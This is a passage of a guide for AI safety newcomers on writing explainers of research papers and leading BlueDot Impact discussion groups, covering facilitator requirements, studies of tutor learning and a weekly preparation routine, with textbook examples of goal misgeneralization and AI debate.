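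Someone who has claimed that a safety technique will fail on more capable models knows what to look for in the next paper, while someone summarising the literature has to treat everything as potentially relevant. But a newcomer can become attached to a position they took after reading two blog posts. Listing weaknesses and switching sides are meant to prevent this, but they only work if the newcomer can see the weaknesses. An explainer of someone else's research is easier to check, because there is a paper to compare it with and usually an author to ask.

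A newcomer can usefully combine the two methods by explaining a paper and defending one claim about it, for example that the main result depends on an assumption the authors mention only in passing. The newcomer can't get this claim by rearranging the abstract, and the authors can say whether it is wrong.

In his 2025 advice for people entering mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda recommends that newcomers start small experiments early and leave write-ups until they have results of their own to report. Newcomers who work alone can find mistakes in their understanding by running an experiment, without needing a knowledgeable reader. This order suits interpretability especially well because many of its techniques run on small models and give results within hours. It suits conceptual work less well because there may be no experiment to test whether an argument holds, and writing the argument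 out is the closest substitute.

### AI-written summaries

A forum post from the period of these projects was titled *At what point can large language models start to do distillation*, and they can do it now. A reader stuck on a paper can ask an AI model for a summary at their own level and then ask it about any sentence. A newcomer's careful restatement of the same paper offers that reader very little, so the case for publishing one has probably become much weaker since 2022.

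A newcomer can still usefully publish what happened when they ran the paper's code, a mistake the author has confirmed, or the exact point where three beginners went wrong and what corrected their misunderstanding. A model can't supply these by summarising the paper, because they aren't in it.

Writers still benefit from writing an explainer as long as they write it themselves. Someone who polishes a model's draft skips the recall, selection and organising that seem to produce the learning, and may understand the research less well even if the text is better. Using the model to look for errors after the first draft is safer, as it is with a spoken explanation. Polished prose is also weaker evidence of understanding than it was when the contest's judges marked their 48 entries.

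### How to write one

1. **Choose one paper and one kind of reader.** A paper that is already clear leaves little to reorganise. One of the harder papers on a reading list is a better choice, provided the newcomer can follow most of it. "Someone who finished an introductory course last month" is a more useful reader to have in mind than "the public".

2. **Draft from memory.** While reading, make notes that explain each step to yourself. Then write the whole explanation without looking at the paper or the notes, and check it against the paper afterwards.

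3. **Add a new example.** Suppose the paper is about AI systems that learn the wrong goal, and its example is an agent trained in a game where a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers move the coin, the agent still runs to the right. A new example needs the same structure: two goals that agree throughout training and then come apart. A warehouse robot would work if it was supposed to move the heaviest boxes first, but every heavy box in training was red, and it now moves light red boxes first. A robot that drops boxes on a wet floor would not work, because it has the right goal and lacks the skill. Working out why the second example fails is a good test of whether the writer has understood the paper.

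4. **Watch a reader use it.** Sit beside someone from the intended audience, or join them on a video call, and ask them to think aloud as they read. Don't help. Then give them something to do with the idea, such as sorting three new cases into those that fit it and those that don't. A reader who says that everything was clear and then sorts them wrongly has found a fault in the explainer.

5. **Ask the author for corrections.** Authors' time is scarce, so send two or three specific questions with the draft, such as whether it states the main assumption fairly. Do this after the reader's test, when the obvious problems are gone. Sometimes the mistake turns out to be in the paper, and finding it is a small piece of original research.

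6. **Decide whether to publish.** Publish if the explainer contains something useful that readers could not get from the paper or from an AI summary of it, and if someone who knows the subject has checked it. Otherwise, give it to a study group or keep it. A published explainer should name the paper and its authors in the first lines and make clear which examples and opinions are new. One writer who proposed a plain-language rewrite of a handbook chapter on ageing met accusations of plagiarism from academics on Reddit, even after explaining that the original author would get full credit. Another commenter thought that a link and one sentence of credit would satisfy almost any author. Asking for corrections first largely avoids the problem, because the author then knows about the explainer before it appears.

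## Leading a discussion group on an AI safety course

Someone who leads a discussion group gets questions every week from people who have just read the same papers, while someone who writes an explainer may wait weeks for a reader's question. But facilitators do little explaining, and BlueDot Impact, whose courses many newcomers take, no longer recruits beginners as facilitators.

### What a facilitator does each week

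On BlueDot Impact's courses, participants do the reading and written exercises alone, then meet online for two hours in groups of about eight. BlueDot's *Facilitate our courses* describes the facilitator's role as "Discussion Leadership, Not Lecturing". Facilitators ask probing questions, get participants to respond to one another and adjust the session to the group. They don't have to design the session. For the AI alignment course, *Template Session Plans* (2024) contains activities that facilitators copy into the group's shared document just before the meeting.

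On BlueDot Impact's blog, Chris, a facilitator and medical doctor moving into biosecurity, describes a typical week. Two days before the session, Chris reminds everyone to prepare and asks which exercise each person has chosen, so that they don't all pick the same one. Chris skims the session plan, does the reading with the plan in mind, and copies open questions into the shared document. Chris then writes an answer to each exercise, because having one ready makes it easier to challenge a participant's answer. During the session, Chris keeps time, gives priority to people who haven't spoken, signals to anyone who has talked for more than a minute or two, and listens in on the breakout rooms with the microphone off.

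Most of this work is chairing, which teaches a person more about running a discussion than about the subject. The written answers are the part most likely to improve Chris's grasp of it.

### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

In late 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Members knew very different amounts, and keen beginners tended to drift away. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered to put together a structured curriculum. In early 2021, Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each took five leaders of local AI safety groups through it over seven weeks, partly to prepare them to facilitate later rounds. That summer the programme, AGI Safety Fundamentals, had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

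The team behind it founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to work only on courses. As the courses grew, the requirements for facilitators rose. For the round in early 2022, the organisers wanted people who already knew at least half the readings in one curriculum and could summarise them. Later, under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot asked for familiarity with the curriculum and past work in a relevant area. By April 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator* listing required knowledge "well beyond our curriculum" and excluded people without direct experience in the field. BlueDot's own page still had the same requirements in December.

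| Period | Knowledge | Experience | Time and pay for one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | At least half the readings | No facilitating experience needed | About 4 hours a week for 8 weeks, £800 |
| Later, as AI Safety Fundamentals | The curriculum | Past work in a relevant area, such as machine learning or public policy | About 5 hours a week for 14 weeks, including training, £1,180 |
| 2026 | Well beyond the curriculum | Direct experience in the field, such as research or governance | About 5 hours a session for 5 or 6 sessions, $250 a session |

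At the 2026 rate, facilitating BlueDot Impact's five-session *AGI Strategy* course takes about 25 hours and pays $1,250, while the six-session technical course takes about 30 hours and pays $1,500. Facilitators spend three of the five hours for each session preparing. *AGI Strategy* runs over either five weeks or five days. The five-week version suits a facilitator who wants to learn, because it leaves a week between sessions to look things up.

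The higher bar also means facilitators stand to learn less. In summer 2021, facilitators had on average read 68% of the core readings before they started, so about a third were new to them. A facilitator who meets the 2026 requirements has little left to learn from the readings. Enthusiastic reports from the early rounds therefore describe a different job from the one BlueDot now advertises.

### Where a newcomer can still lead a group

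BlueDot Impact calls running an independent version of its courses "largely permissionless". A student society, a workplace group or a few friends can adapt its reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents, provided they credit BlueDot and make clear that they are running the course themselves. They can also use its facilitator training materials, which include a resource on questioning techniques. Only leaders of official local groups need to have facilitated for BlueDot before or to know the field well.

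Setting up a course takes much longer than leading a group on an existing one. A student in Christchurch, New Zealand, put about 150 hours into an eight-week course based on BlueDot's materials, five or six times what BlueDot expects of a facilitator. Around nine people came each week, most of them computer science students. The university's computer science society helped advertise it and the local effective altruism group gave some money, but the organiser still had to adapt the slides and recruit people who often didn't yet see why AI safety mattered.

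An easier way to start is to lead one session of a course someone else is running. In summer 2021, some facilitators had participants choose a week, present a summary of its readings and lead that discussion. Anyone taking a course can offer to do this. They also get to explain the material, which a regular facilitator mostly leaves to others.

### What facilitators say they learned

AI Safety Fundamentals told prospective facilitators that most "still end up learning a lot", partly by researching questions they couldn't answer on the spot. This claim comes from a recruitment page and has no figures to support it. The summer 2021 organisers surveyed their facilitators, but only 15 of the 28 replied. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the programme to someone interested in AI safety at 8.6 out of 10, and their comments mentioned a deeper understanding of the literature.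 But people can recommend a programme for many reasons besides what they learned. Nobody tested the facilitators' knowledge, although the organisers listed a survey of participants' understanding as a possible improvement.

Mitchell Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* is a more detailed record. Reynolds took the course in 2021, then led one group in 2022 and another in 2023 as a paid facilitator. In 2023, Reynolds set out to condense about 30 hours of reading and discussion into a 30-minute summary, partly to "solidify" their understanding. The first three weeks are in Reynolds's own words, with opinions and new examples. Week 4 has three definitions followed by several paragraphs labelled "ChatGPT", and weeks 5 and 6 are blank. Reynolds may have understood those weeks well, but the gaps suggest that it is hard to keep writing a full summary every week while facilitating. A newcomer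 would probably do better to write up one difficult idea.

The Christchurch organiser also reported learning a great deal, and was glad to have started before feeling ready. All these people chose to facilitate, and anyone who regretted it had less reason to fill in a form or write a post. Their reports of learning a lot may also be inaccurate, as the surveys of students who taught an AI model suggest. Even if the reports are accurate, they don't show whether the facilitators would have learned more by spending the same 25 or 150 hours reading or coding.

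### What experiments suggest

The closest experiments study tutors, who usually teach one learner and explain much more than a facilitator does. These experiments are some evidence that people learn by answering questions. In Roscoe and Chi's 2008 experiment, students who tutored a peer and answered questions learned more than those who lectured to a camera. Kobayashi found in 2021 that tutors learned from explaining, and learned more from a question-and-answer period afterwards.

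Roscoe and Chi report in *Tutor learning* (2008) that tutors elaborated more and reflected more on their own understanding when a question contained or required an inference. Roscoe later found that tutors who got more conceptual questions did more knowledge-building, which was associated with deeper understanding. This is a correlation, and tutors who explain well may attract better questions. According to Fiorella's review, learners seldom ask such questions. The review also describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2021) in which students who only imagined teaching learned more than students who taught interactively. A discussion leader may learn less from a group that asks nothing difficult than from imagining an audience that does.

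Answering questions also exposes gaps that the tutor must repair. In *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* (2014), Roscoe found that tutors often monitored their own understanding, but many carried on with knowledge-telling, or restating the material. They had more trouble dealing with gaps than noticing them. A facilitator probably faces the same problem, since they can't stop to reread a paper during the discussion.

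*An updated meta-analysis on the effect of peer tutoring on tutors' academic achievement*, which covers tutoring in general, pooled 16 articles and found an average gain for tutors of d = 0.43, or 0.38 after a correction for unpublished results. The larger figure would put the average tutor at about the 67th percentile of the comparison group. Roscoe and Chi (2007), in *Understanding Tutor Learning*, called tutors' gains "often underwhelming". All the tutoring in the meta-analysis took place in educational settings, and tutors in secondary school gained more than those in primary school or at university, so adults may gain less. Structured tutoring had a larger effect than unstructured tutoring (0.80 against 0.40), which is a reason to use a session plan, though with so few studies the gap could come from other differences between them.

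A facilitator who follows the instruction not to lecture does little of the explaining, so any gain should come mainly from preparation and questions. The average effect of 0.84 for people who prepared and then taught face to face is therefore too high an estimate for a facilitator, and the 0.50 for people who only prepared is closer.

Facilitators also ask far more questions than they answer, and there is much less evidence that asking helps them learn. Kobayashi (2022), in *Learning by Preparing Pedagogical Questions*, noted that few researchers had tested whether tutors benefit from it. A benefit seems plausible, because someone who writes a good question has to know where an idea is difficult. Watching learners use the material may help too. Kobayashi cites two studies in which tutors who taught and then watched their learners take a test understood the material better than tutors who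 taught repeatedly. Facilitators can come closest to this by listening in on a breakout room.

### The risk to participants

A discussion group can share a mistake without noticing it, and participants often assume the facilitator would catch it. Participants in summer 2021 valued facilitators for adding context that the readings lacked. Some were also deciding on their careers. On average, those who answered the final survey put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68%, and recalled it as 57.5% before the course.

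Experience with the course doesn't remove the risk. In the 2023 summary, Reynolds illustrates outer misalignment, a flaw in the objective itself, with the dodo, which could reproduce but did not survive the arrival of sailors. The example seems to fit a different problem, since the objective stayed the same while the birds' surroundings changed in ways they could not cope with. The slip is easy to make. Inner and outer alignment were among the topics that participants in 2021 often still found confusing at the end of the course.

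It is not known how much harm an inexperienced leader does. A few of the 2021 groups dwindled to nothing while others thrived. The organisers responded by planning better vetting, training and matching, but did not report whether the failed groups had less knowledgeable facilitators. A group led by a beginner is probably worth having for friends who would otherwise not read the papers. The case is weaker when participants could join a group with an expert or expect the leader to advise them on careers.

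A beginner who leads a group should say in the first session that they are a beginner and describe their role as chairing. This may make the discussion more honest. In Christchurch, participants tended to stay within their existing social groups, which made them less willing to share views they were unsure of, and the organiser wished they had done more to make it acceptable to be wrong. The leader can ask someone who works in the area to join for half an hour in the hardest week.

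### A weekly routine

Suppose the topic is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. One reading is about debate, a proposal in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them.

1. Do the reading, then write answers to the session's exercises from memory. Compare them with the sample answers, and go back to the reading wherever they differ.

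2. Write down two or three points that are likely to confuse people. Participants might assume, for example, that the judge has to know the subject as well as the models do. Kobayashi's experiment gave only weak support for predicting confusions, so ten minutes is enough.

3. Prepare questions that participants can't answer by repeating the reading. "What is debate?" asks for a summary. "If both models share a mistaken belief, what will the judge see?" requires an inference, because neither model would challenge the mistake.

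4. When someone asks a question, let the group try first, then answer it and say how sure you are. A facilitator who passes every question back to the group loses the part of teaching that helped tutors in the experiments.

5. Keep a list of questions that nobody could answer, in the words the person used. Include any that you answered vaguely. Someone might ask whether debate still works when one model is much more persuasive than the other.

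6. Within a day or two, spend an hour on the one or two questions that matter most. Look for a paper that tests the point, and send the group a few sentences with the source and whatever remains uncertain. If it contradicts something you said in the session, start the next one with the correction.
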